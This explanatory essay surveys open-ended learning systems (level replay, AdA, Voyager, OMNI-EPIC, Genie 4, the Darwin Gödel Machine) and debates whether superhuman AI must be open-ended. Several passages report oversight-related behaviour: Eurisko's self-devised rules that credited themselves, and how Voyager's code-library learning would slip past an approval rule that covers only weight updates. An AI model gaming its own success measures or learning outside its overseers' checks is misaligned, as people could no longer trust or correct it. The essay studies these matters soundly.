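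The three levels above can serve as an example, with their regrets as scores. In the main experiment, both ρ and β were 0.1. The maze with the detour ranks first and gets a weight of 1, the open room gets 1/1,024 and the walled-in goal 1/59,049, so P_S is about 99.9% for the maze. If the agent last played the maze one attempt ago, the open room three attempts ago and the walled-in goal six attempts ago, P_C is 10%, 30% and 60%. Combining P_S and P_C gives replay chances of about 91% for the maze, 3% for the room and 6% for the walled-in goal. The impossible level still comes up occasionally, but only so that the program can check whether its score has changed. A version that stores only the highest-scoring levels could drop it.

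Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels. With replay, the average test return was 128% of that achieved by training on randomly chosen levels. It rose to 176% when the researchers added a method that alters the training images. The improvement from replay alone was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games.

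In a separate maze game with about four billion possible levels, an agent that chose among only 6,000 of them did better than one that drew at random from them all. It gradually moved to harder levels without any information about their difficulty. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses essentially the same replay rule.

The 2021 paper connected replay to regret and suggested an odd improvement, which was to train on less data. When the agent tries a new random level, the program should score the level without updating the agent's weights. It should update them only after replays. The reason lies in a bound that Jiang and colleagues proved. At equilibrium, if replay picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible by at most

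2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and p is the share of training that uses replayed levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training uses replays, the bound is 1. This is no guarantee at all, since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. With 90% replays the bound falls to 0.2, and with replays alone it is zero. In their experiments, agents trained this way also did better on mazes and Formula 1 tracks designed by people.

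The theory assumes access to the true regret, but in practice the program has to estimate it. One estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level for the best achievable return. This has the same weakness as PAIRED's second agent, because a level that the agent could solve but has never solved looks much like an impossible one.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) brought back POET's idea of making new levels by changing old ones. Its algorithm, ACCEL, edits levels it has replayed and keeps the edited versions with high regret. ACCEL trains one general agent, while POET trains a specialist for each course. ACCEL also needs only one desktop graphics processor, whereas each original POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

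### XLand and AdA

DeepMind used this kind of replay on a much larger scale to train AdA in a simulated world called XLand. The second version of XLand has 25 billion task variants, each of which combines a layout of the world with a game to play there.

The researchers tested AdA on tasks they had kept out of its training. As training went on, AdA could handle more of these tasks, either at the first attempt or after a few tries, and the ones it could handle required more complex skills. According to Hughes and colleagues, a person watching its progress would keep seeing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. They therefore call AdA open-ended only over that limited period, which their formal definition allows.

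They attribute the plateau to tasks that were not rich enough and to AdA's neural network being too small. If the network was the main limit, a larger one could have gone on learning in the same world, but if the tasks were, it would have reached the same plateau, perhaps sooner.

Even 25 billion tasks could be too few, because the number of variants is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A game with a thousand colours of ball and a thousand colours of box has a million variants of "put this ball in that box", but an agent that has learned a few of them has probably learned them all. In the maze game with four billion levels, 6,000 levels were enough for better results than random practice on the full set, which is some evidence that the number of variants matters little.

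### Agents that set their own goals

In the systems so far, a separate part of the program chooses the task and the agent tries to do it. An agent can also pick its own goals in a world that stays the same, much as a child with a box of bricks decides to build a tower. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed this work and called such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". To have a goal in this sense, an agent must be able to represent it and tell whether it has achieved it. If the goal is a position in a room, for instance, the agent succeeds if it ends up close enough.

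Most goals an agent could pick are useless for training because they are trivial or out of reach. In asymmetric self-play, a demonstrator agent looks for the simplest task that a learner cannot yet do and carries it out first, which proves that the task is possible. PAIRED addresses the same problem with its antagonist, but Dennis and colleagues point out that it creates new environments, while asymmetric self-play only produces new ways to behave in an existing one.

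Another method trains a teacher network to propose places for the agent to reach in a maze. The teacher's reward depends on whether the agent needs more or fewer steps than a threshold to get there, and the threshold rises steadily during training. People chose how quickly the goals get harder. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2013, has a more general aim. It searches for the simplest problem that its current solver cannot yet solve.

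#### Voyager

Voyager is a program that plays Minecraft with the help of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The language model both sets the goals and works out how to reach them:

1. It receives a description of what the player is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has already completed or failed. It then proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It writes a short computer program that plays the game to carry out the task.
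3. The program runs. If something goes wrong, the language model reads the error messages and the state of the game, and revises the code.
4. Another request to the language model checks whether the player has completed the task. If so, the program goes into a skill library with a description of what it does.

When a later task resembles an earlier one, Voyager retrieves the relevant programs and builds on them. For example, a program for making an iron pickaxe can use one for mining iron. Hughes and colleagues credit Voyager with unlocking Minecraft's "tech tree", the sequence of materials and tools in which each stage makes the next possible.

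Voyager gets better at the game and directs its own learning, but GPT-4's weights never change. Everything Voyager learns is stored in the library as readable code, so a rule that defines learning as a change to a model's weights would not cover it. A supervisor who had to approve every weight update would have nothing to review. Requiring approval for each new task or library entry would bring Voyager's learning under review, with a constant stream of requests.

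GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data, so what people had already written about the game strongly influenced the order in which Voyager chose its goals.

### Language models as judges of interest

Regret and prediction error measure whether an agent can still learn something from a task, but not whether that thing is worth learning. Clune's example was the digits of pi, and ordinary tasks have the same problem. An agent that can stack three blocks may still have something to learn about stacking four, then five, so a measure of learning progress could keep it stacking blocks for a very long time.

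OMNI, a system that Clune helped to develop, therefore adds a language model to help choose tasks. The system estimates which tasks the agent is getting better at. It also tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be interesting to learn next. The agent spends most of its training on tasks that it is getting better at and that the language model classes as interesting. People defined the set of tasks that OMNI chooses from.

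OMNI-EPIC uses the language model to invent tasks as well as judge them. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, including ones the agent failed to learn. To make a new task, it retrieves related ones, and the language model proposes something different that the agent might be able to learn. The language model then writes the code for the world and the reward. The system compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new. The agent trains on the tasks that pass, and the system adds the outcome to the archive.

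Tasks written as programs can vary much more than tasks in POET, since a program can describe a kitchen or a moving bridge as easily as a row of stumps.

The language model learns what counts as interesting from human data, which is also the main weakness of the approach. If Lehman and Stanley are right that people often fail to recognise stepping stones, a model trained on human writing may miss the same ones. It would probably reject a million near-identical block towers, an improvement over a simple measure of novelty, but it might also reject an odd-looking task that would have been a stepping stone.

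### Generated worlds

A system can make a new world with a world model as well as with code. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change and how actions will affect it, so a player or an agent can move around in its predictions. Google's *Project Genie* presents world models as part of the company's work towards general AI, which needs agents that can cope with the diversity of the real world. Earlier agents worked in specific environments such as chess and Go.

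Google DeepMind's Genie 2, a world model from December 2024, could turn any single image into a three-dimensional environment. It is hard for a model to keep track of such an environment. In Oasis, a similar system from another developer, a new world replaced the old one whenever the player looked straight up at the sky. Willison (2024) noted that Genie 2 could keep at least some parts of its worlds in memory.

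Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and generated scenes in real time as the user moved. The Decoder reported that agents could perform only a limited range of actions in these scenes and that Genie 3 could not yet reliably simulate several agents together.

The latest version, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, users can change the weather or add people and objects by typing instructions while a scene is running. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that its language model, Gemini, adapts these instructions to the scene and keeps steering events between them. So the software already makes some of the choices about what happens next that the user used to make.

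DeepMind says Genie 4 can help create "infinitely variable simulations" for uses such as training robots and other agents. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which a version of Gemini broke robot tasks into steps that Genie 4 then simulated. The article also reports that such worlds could train SIMA, DeepMind's game-playing agent.

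A scene in Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes. The Indian Express and the Free Press Journal call this double Genie 3's limit, but The Decoder reported that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for several minutes. Two minutes is too short for an agent to practise many tasks from start to finish in one scene, such as making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. Details can also drift in longer simulations, and an agent could learn to rely on these errors.

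A generated scene also doesn't include a goal for the agent. For Genie to serve as POET's generator, another system would have to decide which worlds to make, set a goal in each and check whether the agent had reached it. A language model could do all three, as in OMNI-EPIC. However, OMNI-EPIC can write an exact test of success into its code, while a model judging success in Genie would have to rely on the images and sound.

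### What people fixed and what the systems chose

All of these systems worked inside a space that people had defined. POET's was a short list of obstacles, AdA's was a set of worlds and games, and Voyager's was a commercial video game. Researchers saw two of the systems, the original POET and AdA, run out of novelty, at least partly because their spaces were limited. The Enhanced POET paper expected the same to happen to its system eventually.

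Later designs have mostly responded by making the space larger. A neural network can generate more landscapes than a list of obstacles can, and program code can describe even more. The limits of Genie's worlds are harder to state because they depend on what the model learned from its training data, not on a list of settings. As the spaces have grown, the systems have also taken over more of the choices, such as which level to replay and what counts as success.

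| System | What people fixed | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| Original POET | The robot's body, the kinds of obstacle and their maximum sizes, the score limits for new courses | Which courses to add, and which agents to move between them |
| Enhanced POET | The robot's body, the task of walking across a landscape, the score limits | The shape of the ground, and which agents to move |
| PAIRED | The kind of obstacle, the reward for reaching the goal | Where to put the walls, the start and the goal |
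| Prioritised level replay | The game, its level generator and the rule for scoring levels | Which earlier levels to play again |
| AdA | The 25 billion task variants, the rule for ranking them, the size of the network | Which variants to train on, and when |
| Voyager | Minecraft, the commands available to the player, the language model and its instructions | The next task, the code for it, and which stored skills to reuse |
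| OMNI-EPIC | The physics simulator, the language model and its instructions | The task, the world, the reward, and whether the task was interesting enough to keep |
| Genie 4 | The training data and, for each world, the user's prompts | The details of the scene, its response to actions, and some events between prompts |

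## Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

In their 2024 position paper, Hughes and colleagues called open-endedness "an essential property" of any superhuman AI, meaning one that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. If they are right, a ban on open-ended systems would also ban superhuman AI. But "essential" could mean that a superhuman AI must make open-ended discoveries, that it must come out of an open-ended training process, or that it must choose its own goals. Hughes and colleagues support some of these claims better than others, and all three depend on what counts as open-ended.

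### The formal definition

Suppose a system puts out a numbered series of artifacts. An observer studies the first t of them and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how far off the prediction is. Chance may affect what the system produces, so Hughes and colleagues use the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is the average over many runs of the same system. They call the system open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

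- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads the history of physics. If the student knows only Newton's mechanics, they will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but each paper they read makes the later ones less surprising.

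The loss ℓ(t, T) = T − t is a simple case that meets both conditions:

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses grow from left to right, so there is always a harder artifact further on. They also shrink from top to bottom, so every extra artifact helps.

An earlier definition, from Sigaud and colleagues' *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), required only that the process never stop producing things the observer considered new. Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that excluded endless but meaningless variety, such as random noise on a television screen.

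### Two noisy televisions

Imagine a television that shows nothing but static. Each screen is a fresh random sample, and the observer tries to predict its brightness. If the brightness has variance σ² and the observer predicts the average of the t screens seen so far, the expected squared error on any later screen is

σ²(1 + 1/t)

This falls as t grows, so the television is learnable. But T does not appear in the formula, so the thousandth screen is no harder to predict than the next one, and the television fails the novelty condition.

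If someone with a remote control keeps switching the television to a random channel unrelated to the earlier ones, the observer keeps seeing new things. But knowing the old channels doesn't help to predict the next, so this television fails on learnability. It may also fail on novelty, because an observer who knows nothing about future channels will find them all equally hard to predict.

### A random walk

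The two conditions do not exclude pure chance, although the television examples suggest that they do. A random walk, which Hughes and colleagues do not discuss, meets both.

A person stands on a long line, tosses a coin every minute and takes one step left or right depending on the result. The artifacts are the person's positions. Steps in either direction are equally likely, so a sensible observer predicts that the person's future position will be their current one. The squared error is 1 after one step and, because the steps are independent, averages n after n steps. The expected loss is therefore exactly T − t, as in the table, and the walk meets both conditions forever, even though nobody would call it inventive.

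Hughes and colleagues write that taking the expectation should in principle remove the uncertainty that comes from chance. This works for the static, where chance adds the same amount to every prediction, but not for a random walk, where chance accumulates. They also suggest that a program applying the definition could subtract an estimate of the loss due to chance. All of the error in the walk is due to chance, so nothing would remain and the walk would fail on novelty. However, they offer this as practical advice for estimating the expectation, not as part of the definition. The subtraction also requires an observer who can tell chance from ignorance, which is easy for a coin but hard for a stream of scientific discoveries.

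Their appendix on the subtleties of the definition doesn't mention random walks either, but it does contain a possible answer. It proposes another version of learnability, in which a longer history may sometimes make a prediction worse as long as the probability of this stays below some small number δ:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

In a random walk, about half of all steps lead away from the distant position being predicted, and seeing one of those steps makes the prediction worse. The walk would therefore fail this version of the condition for any small δ. Hughes and colleagues meant this version to relax the original condition, but it might exclude too much. For example, reading one more physics paper could easily worsen someone's guess about physics a century later.

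They might also reply that a bored observer can choose a loss that ignores the walker's position, just as the research student pays attention to a paper's method and ignores its font. But they require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, so the observer cannot change it after finding the system dull.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. They propose a definition based on reward for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as which slot machine to play, and receives a reward that depends on facts it doesn't know. They ask how much information about those facts the agent needs to earn a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward, with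 the information it needs growing in proportion to time.

A choice among eight slot machines is not open-ended, however much they pay, because three bits are enough to identify any one of them. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is like an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by a hidden amount. Most switches lower it, but about one in six raises it, so an agent that finds the good switches can always earn more by testing further along the row. By this standard the random walk offers very little, because an agent that bets on the next step has only two options and can never use more than one bit. However, Zhu and Van Roy have worked this out only for bandit problems, and many of the artifacts that interest people, such as proofs and works of art, have no agreed reward.

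Other researchers doubt that measurement is the right place to start. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not just try to quantify it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) takes up this view, with which Hughes and colleagues had explicitly disagreed. The random walk gives Stepney and Hickinbotham some support, because it can have the same losses as an inventive process, and only the mechanism distinguishes the two.

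### The observer and the time limit

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, as with the aircraft designs. Hughes and colleagues also consider AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in AlphaZero's play. A human expert would find its successive versions surprising and instructive. An average player would be surprised earlier in AlphaZero's training but would eventually stop learning from it, because its play would become too strange to imitate.

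A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit, as AdA did for about a month, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any period, however long. The limit can also come from the observer. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order may find them open-ended until their memory is full, after which a longer history stops helping. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, even if they once read everything it depends on.

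This causes a problem for the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended. Suppose an AI produces proofs that no mathematician can follow, even after years of study. No human can learn from them, so the system is no longer open-ended for human observers, although it is more capable than ever. Hughes and colleagues recognise that a superhuman AI might still judge itself open-ended when people no longer did, and they hold that human observers should take precedence where safety is concerned. People may therefore want to require a superhuman AI to be open-ended for humans, but such an AI could exist without meeting that requirement.

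### AlphaGo and foundation models

Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an example of an open-ended but narrow system. Its artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy during training. It learned to play moves that a professional would hardly ever choose, and used them to beat the best human players. AlphaGo is learnable to human experts because people who study its moves do better against it, and it remains novel to them because further training produces versions that beat even those people.

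Like Clune, Hughes and colleagues note that self-play at Go leads only to skill at Go. The rules of Go kept the search manageable, and people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. AlphaGo also could not be open-ended forever, since Go has a finite number of positions and a program that played perfectly would produce no more surprises. Novelty and learnability also do not guarantee that a system has explored its subject thoroughly. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

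The definition covers other narrow systems too. *ROTATE* (2025) applies it to a method that trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and concludes that the method is open-ended.

Foundation models are the opposite case, general but not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues compare a model trained on a fixed dataset to the television that shows static. An observer who had learned everything in the data could predict the model's output except for its randomness. No person can learn that much, so a model may seem open-ended to people for a long time. People notice its limits sooner in narrower areas, such as tasks that require planning.

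They admit two complications. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions, so the dataset is not really fixed. A model also responds to the text it is given, and could in principle keep recombining ideas in new ways if something outside the model checked the results. Both complications weaken the comparison for a system that writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, because the results of its attempts add information that was not in the original data.

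### The argument for "essential"

The case that Hughes and colleagues make can be set out in six steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People and societies keep inventing new knowledge and technology, and this invention is open-ended.
3. A superhuman AI must therefore be capable of open-ended discovery.
4. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, and a larger dataset is unlikely to make it so.
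5. Developers cannot efficiently collect the necessary experience in advance, because it depends on what the system has already produced and on what its observer has learned from that.
6. The fastest route to superhuman AI is therefore to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms that gather data as they go.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what a superhuman AI could do, and steps 4 to 6 are about how to build one. The conclusion in step 6 is about speed. Self-chosen goals do not appear in any of the steps.

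### Would a superhuman AI make open-ended discoveries?

Hughes and colleagues offer little support for step 3, which they present as following from the definition of superhuman AI. It follows only if the "wide range of tasks" includes making discoveries without end. The definition describes how well an AI performs, while open-endedness is a property of a series of artifacts over time, and an AI could perform at a superhuman level without being open-ended.

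A model that answered any question in medicine, law or engineering better than any specialist, but was never trained again, would produce nothing if left alone. But people who learned from its answers would ask new questions, and together the people and the model might make open-ended progress. Hughes and colleagues discuss such joint systems, in which humans and AI build on each other's knowledge.

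They could reply that such a model is not fully superhuman, since human scientists can find their own questions. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes step 3 true by definition and doesn't cover an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything else. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026), Genewein and colleagues take a similar approach, treating intelligence as a kind of search and identifying superintelligence with "super-creativity".

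Cao and Yang agree that stronger intelligence needs open-ended innovation, but they set a higher standard for it. They distinguish searching for an answer within a given set of concepts from inventing a concept that makes new answers possible. Negative numbers, for instance, gave meaning to calculations that mathematicians had ruled out. To count as an advance, a new concept must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own description. It must also let the system solve some problems that it could not have solved before with the same amount of searching.

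Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics, and ask whether it could come up with the idea of number and use it again later. They say that no current system can do this in general, but they acknowledge DreamCoder as a limited exception. DreamCoder is a program that writes programs. It picks out pieces of code that recur in its solutions and turns them into new building blocks, though only for tasks that people have given it.

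They rank systems from level 0 to level 3, reserve level 3 for open-ended innovation, and find no system that reaches it. They place AlphaZero near the bottom because people supplied both its moves and its standard of success. Hughes and colleagues regard the same family of programs as a model case of open-endedness. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the argument. If AlphaGo is open-ended, then open-endedness already exists and is clearly not enough for general AI. If only level 3 counts, nobody has yet built an open-ended system, so there is no example to show that one would lead to superhuman AI.

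### Does an open-ended process have to train it?

Hughes and colleagues think that training a superhuman AI on a fixed dataset would be inefficient, though not impossible. They accept that if anyone ever builds one, it will have trained on some total body of data, which could in principle have been assembled beforehand. But to learn from a fixed dataset how to make discoveries, a model would need records of how people made them, including the failed attempts and changes of mind, and people seldom write these down. It would be quicker to have the system form hypotheses, test them and build on the results, as scientists do.

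If open-ended training were the only possible route to superhuman AI, banning it would prevent such AI from being built. If it is only the fastest route, a ban might delay superhuman AI without preventing it.

#### Exploration beyond a fixed dataset

An earlier paper, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), makes a stronger claim. It argues that an "increasingly general intelligence", a system that keeps becoming more general, arises if and only if the system explores in an open-ended way, searching for useful data beyond any fixed dataset or simulator. The paper calls one model more general than another if the first performs acceptably on more tasks and does at least as well on every other task that the second can handle.

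The "only if" part is plausible, since a system cannot keep improving forever on data it has exhausted. But a superhuman AI only has to reach a certain level and could then stop improving, so this doesn't show that it must be open-ended. Jiang and colleagues also write that an increasingly general intelligence will eventually overtake any system that isn't increasingly general, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. An agent could master one new card game after another without ever learning to translate, and would then never count as more general than a fixed model that translates well.

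Their practical argument is more convincing. They describe a virtual assistant that shops online and happens to find good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so it collects more data there and gets better at using the site. This leads to more visits, until it never looks anywhere else, even though other shops may be cheaper. They call this the bootstrap problem. A system that simply retrains on its own experience can get stuck because its habits determine what it experiences, so something has to look for data that reveal its weaknesses.

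A person can choose which data the system learns from. If the assistant does badly on questions about songs, its developers can use a program to collect lyrics. Jiang and colleagues say that expert guidance and automatic search can be combined, although they warn that depending on people is expensive and introduces human biases. Hughes and colleagues cite this paper to support their claim that a superhuman system must learn which data to learn from, but Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the system or its designer chooses the data.

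*NOVA* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for keeping people involved. A model can discover only what it has a realistic chance of producing. If it retrains on its own accepted outputs without any outside anchor, early successes can crowd out alternatives it has not yet found. A person can widen the model's range by steering it towards something it would not usually produce. Cao and Yang, who describe a result of this kind, note that it assumes retraining does not widen the range by itself. Under that assumption, human guidance would make a system's discoveries more varied. The opposite worry is that a supervisor would reject useful stepping stones. Guidance could have either effect, depending on whether the person mostly proposes new directions or mostly rejects them.

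#### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) reach a similar conclusion without relying on a definition of open-endedness. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and Silver led AlphaGo. They argue that a model that imitates people can match many human abilities but will probably not surpass people in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are not in the existing data, so a system has to find them by acting and observing the results.

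Silver and Sutton make the same argument about rewards. In a common training method, people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the model suggests an experiment whose value the judge can't recognise, it gets no credit. They therefore want rewards based on what happens in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, for example, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

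They also argue that a system trained only on human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing their ideas against the world.

The historical point is persuasive, but it shows only that someone has to run the tests. A model that never learns from experience could propose experiments for people to carry out, and its developers could add the results to the next training set. That would be slower and would leave people in charge of what the model learned. Silver and Sutton's best evidence for learning from experience also comes largely from games and mathematics, where success is easy to check. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this type did not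 move from simulations to the real world, where goals are harder to define.

### Has progress from passive data reached a plateau?

Part of the case for open-ended training is a 2024 forecast by Hughes and colleagues that the gains from scaling alone, with models trained on passive data, would "soon plateau" before reaching superhuman AI. Passive data are text, images and video that already exist, rather than data a system gathers by acting. The forecast had no date. Hughes and colleagues also cited research suggesting that developers might soon run out of high-quality text and images.

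In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that progress driven only by human data was "demonstrably slowing", but they gave no measurements. They also estimated that developers had used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon would.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but developers did not rely on passive data alone, so the improvement does not refute the forecast. Silver and Sutton describe two examples of this change. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its language model developed problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning without being taught them directly.

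More recent discoveries fit the same pattern. Cao and Yang (July 2026) found that AI had advanced fastest where a program can easily check results, as in mathematics, coding and algorithm design. In most of this work, people supply the problem, the form an answer can take and the test of success. The system generates attempts and learns or selects from the results, but it does not decide what to work on.

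It is hard to say how much of the progress would have happened without reinforcement learning. Testing this directly would require training a series of ever larger models only on passive human data. Released models have usually been trained with reinforcement learning as well, so their scores cannot show whether passive data alone reached a plateau. The forecast remains unconfirmed, although the change in training methods suggests that many developers also thought passive data would not be enough.

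The results weaken the step from "passive data are not enough" to "systems must invent their own tasks", because reinforcement learning on tasks that developers chose has been a productive third option. Nobody knows how far this approach will go. It might run out of useful tasks, as POET and AdA did, or stall in fields where no program can check the answers.

Hughes and colleagues could reply that reinforcement learning was one of the four routes they proposed, along with self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary search. A language model that keeps finding surprising but understandable proofs might be open-ended for a while by the standard they applied to AlphaGo. But then open-endedness may require no more than a hard problem, an automatic checker and a lot of practice. The claim that superhuman AI needs open-endedness would be easier to believe, but we could infer much less from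 it about whether people have to give up control over what a system learns.

### Does it have to choose its own goals?

People gave AlphaGo its only goal, which was to win at Go. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, so their definition does not require a system to choose its own goals. They describe agents that set their own goals as an extension of reinforcement learning, and mention Voyager as an early example of similar self-improvement. They also say that the routes they suggest are neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

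Silver and Sutton explicitly leave the goals to users. A user might ask an agent for help learning Spanish, and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on the user's exam results. If the user was unhappy with the outcome, their feedback would adjust the reward. A small amount of human guidance could therefore direct a large amount of learning. The agent would still choose many intermediate steps, such as which exercises to try, so the line between the user's goal and the agent's own goals may not always be clear.

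Cao and Yang come closer to saying that an open-ended system must choose for itself. At the highest level they describe, a system decides which gaps in its knowledge to pursue and revises the standards by which it judges its results. They think this is necessary because a fixed test can miss the value of a new idea. The value of entropy, for example, became clear through the theories and technologies it later made possible, not through a high score on a measure that existed when physicists introduced it.

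Their example also suggests an alternative in which people judge the value of an AI's ideas, just as a community of scientists, many of them working on their own questions, recognised the value of entropy. Cao and Yang warn that a system may exploit its own standards. Eurisko, an early program that improved its own rules of thumb, developed some that gave themselves credit for successes. Human judges would avoid that failure but would work far more slowly.

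People who choose an AI's goals do not necessarily control its learning. Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent whose user gives it the goal of improving the user's fitness. It could then adapt for months to data on the user's sleep, heart rate and exercise without anyone approving each change. Its learning would be system-directed even though it did not choose its top-level goal.

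## What have open-ended systems achieved so far?

Most of the systems described so far learned in mazes, on obstacle courses or in video games. Since 2024, researchers have applied similar methods to software, mathematics and AI research. The most direct comparison of open-ended and directed search in these fields comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a program that rewrites its own code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

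*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes, since a new tool might help one language model and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change first and then measures how well the new version writes software.

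A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The system changes this code. The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to view a file or overwrite all of it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every change, and its weights stayed fixed.

Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
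2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

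Changing an agent's code is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that as an agent gets better at programming, it also gets better at improving itself.

#### How the program picks a parent

The program favours agents that score well and have few offspring. It gives each agent a weight:

weight = s · h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of picking an agent is its weight divided by the total. With three invented agents, the formula gives:

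| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.083 | 33% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 19% |

Agent A has the best score, but the program has already built on it five times, so it is more likely to build on B next, and even C has a reasonable chance. A purely directed search would pick A every time.

#### Scores

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real problems reported in open-source Python software. Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks from Polyglot.

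On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the difference is probably luck, because choosing the best of dozens of agents on a short test tends to favor one that happened to do well on it. The SWE-bench score may be slightly too high for the same reason, since even the strongest agents attempted only 200 tasks.

The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The DGM gave its agents a way to view particular lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial agents.

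Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. Zhang and colleagues found that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. The improvements from Polyglot carried over much less. That agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the test tasks, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it scored 36.8%, only 1.2 points more than the original agent. Many of the changes the DGM made on Polyglot may have worked around weaknesses of o3-mini.

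#### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part of the system contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with a part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: each change builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

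Without an archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad change held back every later agent. This version is a weak baseline, since a sensible directed search would return to its best agent after a bad change, as the version in the last row does. The full DGM scored about 10 points higher than the last-row version on SWE-bench and about 8 points higher on Polyglot, which is the best estimate of what open-ended selection added.

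The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent fits Lehman and Stanley's account of stepping stones. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that always chose the top scorer would probably have discarded them.

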